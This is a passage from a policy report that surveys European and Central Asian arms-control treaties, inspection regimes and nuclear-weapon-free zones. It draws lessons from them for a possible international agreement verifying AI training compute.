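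The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of information about armed forces. Under the version printed in the OSCE yearbook of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, states report the location, authorised strength and major weapons of each army unit down to brigade or regiment. Other states can send small teams to check these units, with one evaluation visit a year allowed for every 60 units declared, up to a maximum of 15. The notification threshold for exercises also fell, to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. States carried out an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Vienna Document*.

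### Ceilings from the Atlantic to the Urals

Notification makes an army more predictable without reducing its size. In March 1989, the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on cutting their weapons. The talks took place within the CSCE framework but excluded its neutral members, so the two alliances could negotiate a treaty without needing Switzerland's or Malta's agreement. By the time they signed it in November 1990, German unification had reduced the number of parties to 22.

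The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty, 1990) set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact in five categories of equipment. It also capped the share that any one country could hold.

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group | Both groups together | Most for any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
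| Artillery | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

The negotiators defined these weapons by features that an inspector could measure. A battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that turns through a full circle. Inspectors were allowed tape measures, torches, video cameras and laptops. They generally could not insist on entering spaces with openings less than two metres wide, since none of these weapons would fit through.

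The treaty covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals and part of Turkey, but not American or Canadian territory or Soviet Asia. Within this area, nested zones allowed fewer weapons towards the centre. Each group could have up to 16,500 tanks in active units overall, but only 7,500 in the innermost zone, which covered Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries. The limits were meant to prevent either group from massing enough armour there for a surprise attack.

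Inspection quotas depended on how much a country declared. Each military unit or storage site with relevant equipment counted as an "object of verification". The inspection protocol, reproduced in the Dutch government's legal database (Overheid.nl 1993), required parties to accept inspections of up to 20 percent of these objects in the treaty's first 120 days. A country with 500 objects could face up to 100 inspections in four months, compared with Stockholm's three a year. The quota fell to 10 percent a year while countries destroyed their surplus equipment, then settled at 15 percent after another period of heavier checks. Parties could not refuse inspections of declared sites but could refuse challenge inspections elsewhere, in which case they had to offer reasonable assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty.

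By the end of the main reduction period in November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors could watch the destruction. NATO countries met some of their obligations by giving surplus equipment to allies, which could scrap older models instead. The 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty records that the parties had met the original overall ceilings (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2001). That is an impressive result for an arms control agreement, even allowing for the Soviet Union's collapse, which left its successors with far more tanks than they could maintain.

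### What the Soviet army moved first

Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved roughly 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals, according to the Soviet government. Some Western estimates were higher. This was about as much equipment as was later destroyed in the entire treaty area. The transfer did not violate the treaty because its ceilings applied only to equipment west of the Urals.

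Western governments objected to this and to a Soviet claim that the treaty didn't cover equipment in divisions recently assigned to coastal defence. The United States held up ratification until both disputes were settled in June 1991. The Soviet government agreed to count the coastal units' equipment and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. The promise about the weapons beyond the Urals was not legally binding, and foreign inspectors had no right to enter the sites in Siberia to check it. Russia finished the work several years late.

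The transfer did less military harm than its size suggests. Much of the equipment stood in the open through Siberian winters, and returning it to Central Europe would have taken a long time and required many trains, which satellites could see. A geographical limit on tanks can work fairly well even when the owner keeps the tanks, because the neighbours worry about how quickly the tanks could arrive.

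Chips would be much easier to move than tanks. The 29,000 H100s in the previous section's worked example would fill about 3,600 servers of eight chips each. At roughly 130 kilograms a server, that is about 470 tonnes, or perhaps half a dozen cargo flights with packaging. The roughly 16,400 tanks that went east weighed well over half a million tonnes. A company would still need a building with power and cooling at the destination, and finding one could take months or years. But governments usually negotiate for that long, and a company that expected a regional cap would have a strong incentive to start building outside the region early. A rule that counts only the chips in the region on the day of signature would reward it for doing so.

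### Who did the checking

The CSCE had no permanent staff when it adopted the Stockholm Document. States sent each other notices, inspection requests and reports through diplomatic channels, and in the document they asked the Swedish government to pass on copies. The CSCE set up offices in the early 1990s, including a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, and states now exchange military information over a communications network. The OSCE's staff support the network, compile information and organise the meetings where states discuss each other's compliance.

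National officers still carry out inspections. Under the CFE Treaty, each party had its own verification unit, such as the On-Site Inspection Agency in the United States, and parties raised disputes in a Joint Consultative Group where each had a seat. This suited the great powers because they did not have to trust international officials with their secrets or depend on them for evidence. However, a small country's protection depended partly on larger allies with enough trained inspectors.

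OSCE personnel have done more in regional conflicts than in the great powers' inspections of each other's homelands. After the war in Bosnia, they helped the former Yugoslav parties inspect one another under a 1996 agreement modelled on the CFE Treaty. From 2014 the OSCE sent several hundred civilian monitors to Ukraine, where they recorded ceasefire violations and checked whether heavy weapons had left the front line, partly with drones and fixed cameras. Participating states had to renew the mission's mandate regularly by consensus, so it closed after Russia refused an extension in March 2022, a month after launching its full-scale invasion.

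These missions show that an OSCE body can do real verification when states give it money, staff and access. But they offer little support for giving an OSCE-style secretariat the duties in the 2025 AI draft. Counting howitzers in a field near Donetsk is a different job from reviewing the code for a training run without leaking it. A state could also still veto every renewal.

### How the agreements came apart

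The first serious CFE dispute concerned the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. Each group could keep 4,700 tanks there in active units, but Russia's share was only 700 after the Soviet collapse. In 1993 Russia asked for higher limits, mainly because of instability in the Caucasus, and at the end of 1994 it went to war in Chechnya, inside the southern flank. Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the limits. Six months later the parties redrew the flank zone and gave Russia more time and a larger allowance.

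A bigger revision followed in 1999, because the treaty still divided Europe between NATO and a Warsaw Pact that had dissolved in 1991. The parties agreed to replace the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. NATO countries declined to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the revision was agreed. Russia said the two issues were unrelated. It also complained that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were not parties to the treaty, so NATO could legally station any number of tanks there.

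In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, although the treaty has a procedure for withdrawal and none for suspension. Russia stopped accepting inspections and supplying data. The United States and its allies kept supplying their own data to Russia until 2011. Russia left the treaty's Joint Consultative Group in 2015 and withdrew completely in November 2023. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty.

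The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lasted longer between the two powers. It let parties fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over each other's territory at short notice, and all parties could buy the photographs. The treaty covered the area from Vancouver to Vladivostok, so the United States and Russia opened their entire homelands to observation flights, which neither had done under the CFE Treaty. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx and von Arx, 2012) describes the three agreements as complementary. The CFE Treaty limited weapons, the Vienna Document covered military activities, and Open Skies gave countries without satellites their own pictures.

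The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002. Russia later restricted observation flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions, and the United States cited these restrictions when it left in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining parties, mostly American allies, to guarantee that they would not share data from flights over Russia with the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

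The Vienna Document still exists, but states have not managed to modernise it since 2011. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) notes that Western countries stepped up calls for an update. When states discussed reissuing it in late 2021, Britain, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France and Russia each attached a separate statement, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting*. In January 2022 Latvia tried to inspect an area of western Russia around Bryansk and Smolensk, and Russia refused, citing the pandemic. Latvia's defence minister called this "a poor excuse" that suggested Russia had something to hide, according to the *Vienna Document* entry. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks after the planned visit.

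Friesendorf and Kartsonaki report that the war has also blocked consensus on core decisions in the wider OSCE, above all the regular budget. Members still agreed in late 2024 on a new secretary general and on extending field missions, and the staff continued projects in less contested areas such as border management. States that support Ukraine funded a programme there through voluntary contributions.

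### Bad design or a broken settlement?

The design of these agreements may be partly to blame for their failure. The CFE Treaty set ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact had dissolved by the time the treaty took effect. The Stockholm Document required 42 days' notice of large exercises but exempted those that begin without warning to the troops, and the Vienna Document kept the exemption. Russia used it heavily. In February 2014 it ordered a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops in its western and central districts while its forces were seizing Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the level that requires observers, and NATO governments said the real total was far higher.

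Still, the parties fixed several problems when they wanted to. The Soviet collapse was a much greater shock to the CFE Treaty than the flank dispute, yet eight successor states agreed in May 1992 on how to divide the Soviet allowance. The 1999 revision dealt with the outdated alliance ceilings, but it failed because of Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, not because of any difficulty in counting tanks. Inspectors can do little when a government no longer minds if others know about its breaches, and most of the breaches that mattered were open. Russia announced its suspension, and for years Azerbaijan declared more equipment than its limits allowed.

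On this evidence, the political settlement explains more of the collapse than the design of the agreements does. European governments and Russia had accepted the agreements when they expected their relations to improve, but Russia came to see the post-Cold War order, especially NATO's expansion, as a loss. This explanation calls for some caution, since almost any failed treaty can be blamed on politics afterwards. The design also mattered. Gaps such as the one for surprise exercises let Russia do alarming things while claiming to comply, which made it harder for other states to respond and probably reduced their confidence in the rest of the agreements.

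Russia's refusal of Latvia's inspection can also be read more hopefully. Because Russia had promised to admit inspectors, the refusal was a warning that every OSCE member could see. An AI agreement with a similar right of entry might be worth having even if a party later refused inspectors, provided the others had planned how to respond. OSCE members had no plan beyond asking more questions.

### Sixteen cyber measures

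The OSCE has more recent experience with software, although none of it involves inspection. Between 2013 and 2016, its members, including the United States and Russia, adopted 16 voluntary confidence-building measures for cybersecurity. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) says they range from exchanging information on doctrines and policies to reporting vulnerabilities. Members also name contact points for use in a cyber incident.

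*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) compares how states have carried out such measures in the OSCE and five other organisations, including the ASEAN Regional Forum. Pleil finds that agreeing on a text is easier than implementing it, partly because negotiators choose wording that everyone can accept and leave the details for later. Progress is easiest to measure for measures that require a concrete step, such as naming a contact point. Many others leave little public evidence of whether states have acted on them. Pleil argues that the conversation itself has value, particularly when relations are bad.

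It is hard to find evidence that the OSCE's cyber confidence-building measures have changed how states behave. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, an attack that the United States later attributed to Russian military intelligence. OSCE members adopted the last five measures three months after the attack. A contact list could have helped Ukraine ask Russia about the attack, but it gave Ukraine no way to check the answer.

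### Proposals for military AI

OSCE members formally discussed military AI from 2019 to 2021 in the organisation's parliamentary assembly and its Forum for Security Co-operation. They considered whether to update the Vienna Document but did not do so. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, thinks an update is unlikely while the war in Ukraine continues, and proposes that states voluntarily apply existing parts of the document to AI.

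Miotto believes states will not let rivals inspect their AI software because they don't want to expose its weaknesses. Experts also lack reliable ways to test whether such systems will behave as intended. He therefore focuses on the equipment the software runs in. He argues that if a country sends an AI-piloted drone to patrol its border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well it navigates. His proposals apply to weapons the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, but not to warships or nuclear command systems.

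Miotto first suggests that states include AI in the information they exchange about defence budgets, research, purchases and doctrine. Other states could then ask questions about this information, but they could not check much of it. Romansky (2025) points out in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that private companies lead AI development and that many products have both civilian and military uses, which makes it difficult to judge what a state has. A country could report its AI spending truthfully and leave out a commercial model that its army uses every day. Miotto also suggests that senior officers discuss the information at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine. Russia's high-level delegates stayed away from that seminar in February 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a headline in SHR Monitor's *2011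 Vienna Document*.

The Vienna Document already requires states to demonstrate new types of major weapons to other members, and Miotto would include those with AI. A state could show an armoured vehicle steering around obstacles without revealing its code. Visitors would learn that the vehicle exists and roughly what it can do under favourable conditions, but not whether the army uses the same software in the field. Updates could also add capabilities soon after the visit, whereas a tank's gun would keep the same calibre.

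Incident reporting has better prospects. The Vienna Document lets states ask each other about dangerous military incidents through designated contact points, and Miotto proposes using this for incidents such as an autonomous drone straying across a border. He also proposes that states share details of these incidents over the OSCE's communications network. The affected country can see the drone, so the other side cannot easily deny the incident. But only the drone's owner has the software logs, so it could blame a navigation failure even if the flight was deliberate. A quick message could still prevent a bad decision in the first hour, and repeated failures of the same kind would make that explanation less believable.

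*Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, by Egel, proposes that states share information about the features of their partially autonomous weapons and their doctrine for using them. Egel hopes this would later provide a foundation for global rules. Knowing a state's doctrine helps other armies anticipate how it will use the weapons. But some weapons have a setting that changes the level of human involvement, and an inspector may be unable to tell from the outside which setting the crew will use in combat.

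*Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (Nadibaidze 2022), written shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, calls for an OSCE declaration committing members to keep humans in control of the use of force. Nadibaidze sees the OSCE's inclusion of both Russia and the United States as its great advantage over NATO and the EU. France, Russia and Britain had all endorsed human control in principle but disagreed about what it meant, so she wanted the declaration to include a common definition. She also acknowledges that there is no way to verify how much control humans have over existing systems. The declaration could shape what armies consider acceptable and give critics a standard to cite, but armies would not be able to tell whether others were complying.

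In 2019, Shakirov suggested a smaller step, a workshop where OSCE members would discuss military technologies. He also wanted them to consider replacing crewed aircraft with drones when observing exercises. A workshop needs no verification, and Moscow might have found a proposal from a Russian analyst easier to accept than a Western one, but the workshop would at best be a first step toward the other ideas.

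None of these proposals deals with the compute used to train large models. The older OSCE methods might suit compute better than they suit military software, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. States could declare data centres as they declared tank depots, accept inspections of a fixed share of them each year, and announce large training runs in advance as they announced large exercises. Inspectors would still have difficulty telling permitted work from forbidden work, because the same chips can do both. They would also need longer inside than the 48 hours allowed under the Stockholm Document, and states would have to drop its exception for sensitive installations.

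In 2026, under Switzerland's chairmanship, the OSCE held a conference in Geneva called "Anticipating technologies – for a safe and humane future". Digital Watch's *UK backs stronger cooperation on AI and frontier technologies at OSCE* reports that Britain's technology envoy, Sarah Spencer, praised the organisation's role in encouraging dialogue and reducing misunderstandings. She said AI could help give early warning of humanitarian crises but could also spread misinformation. The report describes no new commitments on AI.

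China is neither a member of the OSCE nor one of its Asian partners. The United States and China could adopt a method from the organisation, but they would have to use it in another forum.

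## The Shanghai border agreements and the SCO

Chinese officers inspect Russian army units near the shared border every year, and officers from Russia and Central Asia visit Chinese units in return. Two treaties govern these visits. China signed both with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the first in Shanghai in April 1996 and the second in Moscow a year later. The five countries later founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) with Uzbekistan.

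Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in 1969, and both countries kept large armies near the border for the next two decades. By February 1990 they were in their second round of talks on principles for reducing those armies, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990). They signed the principles that April. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan inherited its border with China. The four states then bargained with China as a single side, which the treaties call the Joint Party.

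### The 1996 agreement

The first treaty covers a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border. The UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996) reproduces the full text. On the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border, neither side may hold an exercise in the zone with more than 40,000 troops, and each may hold only one a year with more than 25,000. Further west, the cap on exercises is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks. Within 10 kilometres of the border, neither side may station new units other than border guards. Each side may have four river warships in the zone at once. Russian boats may also visit Khabarovsk and Blagoveshchensk for repairs and public holidays.

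Some of the Shanghai agreement's thresholds match European ones, but the duties attached to them are weaker. The Stockholm Document required 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. For exercises of that size, the Shanghai agreement only encourages a side to invite observers. It requires notice only above 25,000 troops, and then only ten days ahead. Its rule on reinforcements is stricter, requiring notice when a side brings 9,000 troops or 250 tanks into the zone from outside.

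Under the 1996 agreement, the two sides tell each other each December how many troops and major weapons they will have in the zone on 1 January. They must keep the figures confidential, even if the agreement ends. A side with doubts can ask for an explanation and should get one within seven days, or two in an emergency. Neither side has a right to inspect, but the side answering may invite the other to visit "at its own discretion".

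### The ceilings of 1997

The Moscow treaty added limits and inspections. The figures below come from *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz*, a very rough English translation by the Kazakh law firm Заң және Құқық. Each limit applies separately to China and to the four Joint Party states combined. The eastern sector is the long eastern stretch of the Russian-Chinese border, and the western sector is the rest of China's border with the four states.

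| Category | Most for each side | Eastern sector | Western sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, air force and air defence personnel | 130,400 | 119,400 | 11,000 |
| Battle tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 | 90 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 | 220 |
| Artillery of 122 mm or more | 4,540 | 4,510 | 30 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 434 | 0 |

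Border guards have a separate ceiling of 55,000. Our China Story (2025) gives the same total for troops and puts the border's length at more than 7,000 kilometres, so the zone covers roughly 700,000 square kilometres on each side. The ceilings still allow a substantial army in the east. The CFE Treaty's tank limit for the whole of unified Germany was only slightly higher, at 4,166.

The treaty also gives each side some leeway. A side can exceed the personnel ceiling by up to 35 percent for 90 days in a year if it has planned the increase. Equipment that passes through the zone within 15 days doesn't count toward the ceilings. To get below the ceilings, a side could disband units, shrink them or move them out of the zone. The Moscow treaty therefore expressly allows the kind of withdrawal that Western governments had objected to when the Soviet army moved equipment beyond the Urals. Allowing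 withdrawal makes sense for soldiers, though not for chips, because a division 300 kilometres from the border is less of a threat to the neighbour.

After the reductions, each side may carry out up to two inspections a year in each sector. The host can apparently delay a visit to a declared site only for reasons beyond its control. However, the treaty marks out special areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, the two main Russian cities in the zone, and seems to exempt the forces there from on-site inspection. The ceilings still cover those forces, so China has to rely on Russian declarations and its own intelligence for some of the sites it presumably most wants to see.

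A protocol to the treaty appears to prevent either side from using the treaty's maps as evidence in border talks. This let the governments agree where limits applied before settling every territorial claim. An AI agreement that covered Taiwan's chip plants would need a similar provision, although Beijing would probably find it far harder to accept for Taiwan than for a disputed river island.

### Why both powers agreed

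The limits affected a small part of either power's military forces. China had an army of about two million in the 1990s, and the treaty let it keep 115,400 ground troops in the zone. The treaty did not cover missiles with a range above 500 kilometres, so it did not limit either country's nuclear deterrent.

Russia was shrinking its army anyway. The Federation of American Scientists describes a plan to make the reductions over two years as part of Russia's military reform. RFE/RL reported that the Joint Party would cut its troops in the zone by 15 percent. Russia would probably have made its cuts for lack of money, but it could present them as a concession to China.

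Russia and China both had bigger worries than their shared border. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the treaty took seven years to negotiate and reflected growing solidarity against Western influence, particularly NATO's expansion. Moscow praised the treaty as an alternative to expanding military blocs, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) treats as a clear criticism of NATO. In March 1996, a month before the Shanghai signing, China had fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States had responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups. A quiet border made it easier for both countries to concentrate on the United States and its allies, so an arrangement that the parties described as regional had some effect on the wider balance of power.

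The territorial settlement probably mattered just as much. Agreements in 1991 and 1994 had fixed most of the Russian-Chinese border before the two countries limited their forces along it. China and India also signed an agreement on military confidence-building, in November 1996, but they had not agreed where the line between their armies ran, and the agreement provided for no routine inspections. In June 2020 at least 24 soldiers died in a fight between them in the Galwan valley. Two cases can't separate the effect of a settled border from the effect of inspections, but they suggest that limits last when the parties have already stopped competing over the thing limited.

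The border agreements are a discouraging precedent for AI. China and Russia limited forces that neither expected to need against the other, but a cap on compute would restrict what the United States and China currently compete over most, when both think more of it will help them.

### How the inspections work

*中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (杜 and 楚, 2026), a report in the Chinese army's newspaper, describes the first round of inspections in 2026. Nine inspectors from the Joint Party crossed into China at the river port of Tongjiang and spent three days with a patrol boat unit. Chinese officers briefed them on the unit's location and how many of its people were present. The inspectors then toured its equipment stores and barracks, and signed a report. Nine Chinese inspectors visited an air defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan, in Russia, and found that its weapons, staffing and location matched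 the agreements. The two sides also visited border cities and held sports and cultural events.

There are four such rounds a year, with eight inspections in total, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026). This is exactly what the treaty's quotas allow. The second and third rounds of 2026 took place on China's borders with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In late August, Chinese inspectors visited a rocket artillery unit in Russia's Primorye region, according to Interfax's *Представители КНР проинспектировали объекты Восточного военного округа в Приморье*. The year's last visit began on 1 September at a military district headquarters in Jixi, in north-eastern China, according to Sputnik's *中哈吉俄塔五國完成本年度邊境裁軍履約視察* (2026).

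On the Russian-Chinese border that year, Chinese inspectors saw two combat brigades, while the Joint Party saw patrol boats and the offices and warehouses of a local command. Two visits each way are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the geography. Most people in the Russian Far East live close to the border, and the troops are based there too, whereas China has room to keep its stronger units further back. A zone of equal width can therefore burden one side more than the other. The same could happen with an AI agreement if one country's data centres were concentrated inside the agreed region.

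Every published account comes from a participating government and reports full compliance. According to Shi in *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*, Russian officials said after the June visit that the Chinese team had confirmed Russia was meeting its obligations. Outsiders can't test such statements because the data are confidential. OSCE members at least receive each other's inspection reports.

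The agreements are still in force. The 1996 treaty has no end date. The 1997 treaty initially ran until the end of 2020 and renews automatically for five years at a time, so a second extension should have started in January 2026. A Joint Control Group, co-chaired by China and the Joint Party, reviews compliance. It held its 45th session in Beijing in December 2023, according to Khovar's *Tajikistan and China Chair the 45th Session of the Joint Control Group* (2023), and 杜 and 楚 mention a 50th, so it seems to meet about twice a year. In April 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, sent the group a letter for the first treaty's 30th anniversary, promising to uphold the spirit of both treaties (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary of Signing of*, 2026).

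Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* cites the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan as saying that troop levels in 2025 were below the ceilings. This is easy to believe, since Russia has sent much of its eastern army to Ukraine, but it also means that nobody has tested the limits lately. China and Russia have become military partners, and 3,200 Chinese soldiers joined Russia's Vostok exercise as early as 2018. The inspections may have helped build trust between the two countries, but they may equally have survived because trust grew for other reasons. In Europe, a similar system broke down once relations worsened.

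### What the SCO took over

The leaders of the five countries kept meeting every year as the Shanghai Five. In June 2001 Uzbekistan joined them and they founded the SCO. The SCO did not take over the border agreements, though China Daily (2017) describes them as a solid foundation for the organisation and Chinese officials often say the same. Uzbekistan has no border with China and never became a party to the agreements. Neither did the members that joined later: India and Pakistan (2017), Iran (2023) and Belarus (2024). The Joint Control Group still oversees the inspections, and the SCO's staff have no role in them.

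The SCO concentrated on terrorism, separatism and extremism from the start, and the six presidents signed a convention against all three on the day they founded it. Even its agreement on border issues, in the text the SCO published, starts from an earlier agreement on stopping terrorists, separatists and extremists from entering members' territory.

The SCO has two permanent bodies. The secretariat in Beijing prepares meetings and documents under a secretary-general, a post that rotates among the members every three years. The Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure in Tashkent keeps a shared database of people and organisations that members consider terrorist, separatist or extremist, and helps organise joint exercises. Human rights groups complain that governments use this cooperation to pursue political opponents abroad. The Tashkent staff handle sensitive information from rival security services,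 which is one of the harder tasks in the 2025 AI draft. But the information is about third parties, and neither body inspects a member's armed forces or companies.

The SCO's charter requires consensus except for suspension and expulsion, where the member concerned has no vote. Members can pursue a project without the others, so a few of the ten could in theory start an AI register on their own. On contested subjects, the consensus rule often prevents a joint statement. The defence ministers' meeting in Qingdao in June 2025 ended without one because India objected to how the draft dealt with terrorism.

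The organisation has also done little when members have fought each other. In September 2022, about a hundred people died in fighting between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan while both presidents were at an SCO summit in Samarkand. Both countries belong to the Joint Party, but the Shanghai and Moscow treaties limit forces only along the border with China. The two governments settled their shared border through a bilateral treaty in 2025.

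### AI at the Tianjin summit

In the declaration from their Tianjin summit, which ended on 1 September 2025, the SCO's leaders affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. They called for cooperation to reduce its risks and make it more reliable and transparent, and backed a roadmap for AI cooperation that ministers had approved in Chengdu in June. Tajikistan wants to host a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, and Xi Jinping offered to work with other members to build a centre for applying AI.

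These texts don't limit what a member may train, require it to report accidents or let anyone check what it does. If anything, the "equal right" passage supports the case against a cap. It fits China's objection to American export controls. Most SCO members have far too little compute to worry about a cap, and have more to gain from access to Chinese models, training and equipment. That access may well be useful, but the centres are development projects and would need quite different staff and powers to monitor anyone.

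The SCO's work on information security suggests that a more ambitious AI text would probably lead to a shared position that members argue for in other forums. In 2009 SCO members signed an information security treaty that covers cyber weapons as well as information that governments see as harmful to their political systems. It provides for consultation and information exchange but not inspections. Several members then took a voluntary code of conduct to the UN in 2011 and a revised one in 2015. China's main AI proposal, for a world AI organisation, is separate from the SCO.

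### A forum without the United States

The United States reportedly asked for observer status in 2005, and the SCO turned it down. That July, SCO leaders called on the US-led coalition in Afghanistan to set a date for leaving its bases in Central Asia. Admitting the United States now would need the consent of Russia and Iran, and Washington seems very unlikely to ask. The SCO therefore can't host a commitment between the United States and China.

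The SCO could still host an AI agreement between China, Russia and India if all the other members allowed it. But a cap on training would bind China and not its main competitor, the United States. Russia has comparatively little AI compute to offer China in exchange. India has more, including data centres owned by American companies, and could apply an SCO rule to those through its own law. But the companies could train their largest models in the United States instead.

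The two-sided format of the border treaties may be more useful to Washington and Beijing than the SCO itself. Four former Soviet states, together called the Joint Party, shared one set of ceilings and formed joint inspection teams. China therefore dealt with one counterpart, and inspections did not need approval from a wider membership. The United States could similarly form one side with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking equipment. The Joint Party had the advantage, though, of starting as a single country, the Soviet Union, and Russia had most of the troops. American allies would have to agree among themselves how to divide the limits and who could see the data.

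For the SCO, a more realistic subject is AI in weapons near members' borders, such as drones that patrol the Himalayas. China and India might want to tell each other about malfunctions, and a local rule could cover the places where those drones fly. But the two countries have always handled that border bilaterally. After soldiers died in a clash there in 2020, their foreign ministers met on the sidelines of an SCO gathering in Moscow and agreed that their troops should disengage. The two sides took another four years to agree on patrols.

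## Nuclear-weapon-free zones and regional inspectorates

The Shanghai border treaties and the CFE Treaty limited the forces of the governments that negotiated them. Governments in a region can also agree on a treaty among themselves and then ask outside powers to respect it. Latin American states did this in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. States in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia later set up similar zones.

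A power outside the region can't join a nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, but it can sign a protocol, a separate legal agreement attached to the treaty. Every zone has at least one protocol for the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-armed. According to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, these protocols call on the five to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Diplomats call the promise of non-use a negative security assurance because it commits a power to refrain from an action rather than to defend another state.

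### Five ratifications, four with conditions

Brazil proposed a Latin American zone in 1962, and the idea gained momentum after the Cuban missile crisis that October, according to Brazil's contribution to the United Nations' *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025). Protocol I of the resulting treaty is for states with territory in the zone. It required the United States, for example, to keep nuclear weapons out of Puerto Rico. Protocol II contains the negative security assurance. All five nuclear powers ratified it within 12 years of the treaty's opening, and China notes in the same study that they have not all ratified such a protocol for any other zone.

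The Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean (OPANAL) oversees the treaty. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) objects to declarations that four of the five made when they signed or ratified.

| State | Signed Protocol II | Ratified | Main objection from OPANAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | December 1967 | December 1969 | Exception for attacks involving another nuclear power |
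| United States | April 1968 | May 1971 | Exception for attacks involving another nuclear power |
| France | July 1973 | March 1974 | Rejects the zone's boundaries |
| China | August 1973 | June 1974 | None |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | May 1978 | January 1979 | Both of the above |

In its declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Status of the Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 2666 (XXV)* (1971), the United States said it would "have to consider" an attack by a Latin American state with a nuclear power's help incompatible with that state's duties under the treaty. The wording does not cancel the assurance, but it plainly leaves room to do so. The exception was part of the American offer from the start. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Rusk had already included it in the statement he proposed to attach to the US signature.

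France and Russia object to the zone's size because it extends far into the Atlantic and Pacific, where every state has a right to sail. OPANAL answers that the boundaries only mark where the treaty's obligations apply and are not a claim to the water. The treaty expressly excludes the continental United States, whose southern part would otherwise fall inside the zone.

Protocol II forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of an agreement. The four powers call their statements interpretations, but OPANAL considers several of them to be reservations in effect. After 2014, OPANAL drafted replacement wording for each government, but all four said they had no plans to update or withdraw their declarations. In February, on the treaty's 59th anniversary, OPANAL (2026) again asked them to do so.

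The Falklands War of 1982 was probably the nearest thing to a test of the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Several British warships carried nuclear depth bombs south. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so the negative security assurance did not yet protect it, but Britain had accepted Protocol I for the Falkland Islands. In 2003 the British defence ministry acknowledged that the ships had carried the bombs and said the weapons had never entered the islands' territorial waters. If that is right, the protocol may have influenced where the navy took them. But Latin American governments had to rely on Britain's own account, which came 21 years after the war.

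OPANAL, the agency that oversees the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America and the Caribbean, could not have checked whether outside powers' ships carried nuclear weapons. Its members certify twice a year, often late, that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory, and the agency still has no permanent headquarters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global nuclear inspectorate, inspects members' nuclear plants but does not search the outside powers' ships.

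### Southeast Asia's unsigned protocol

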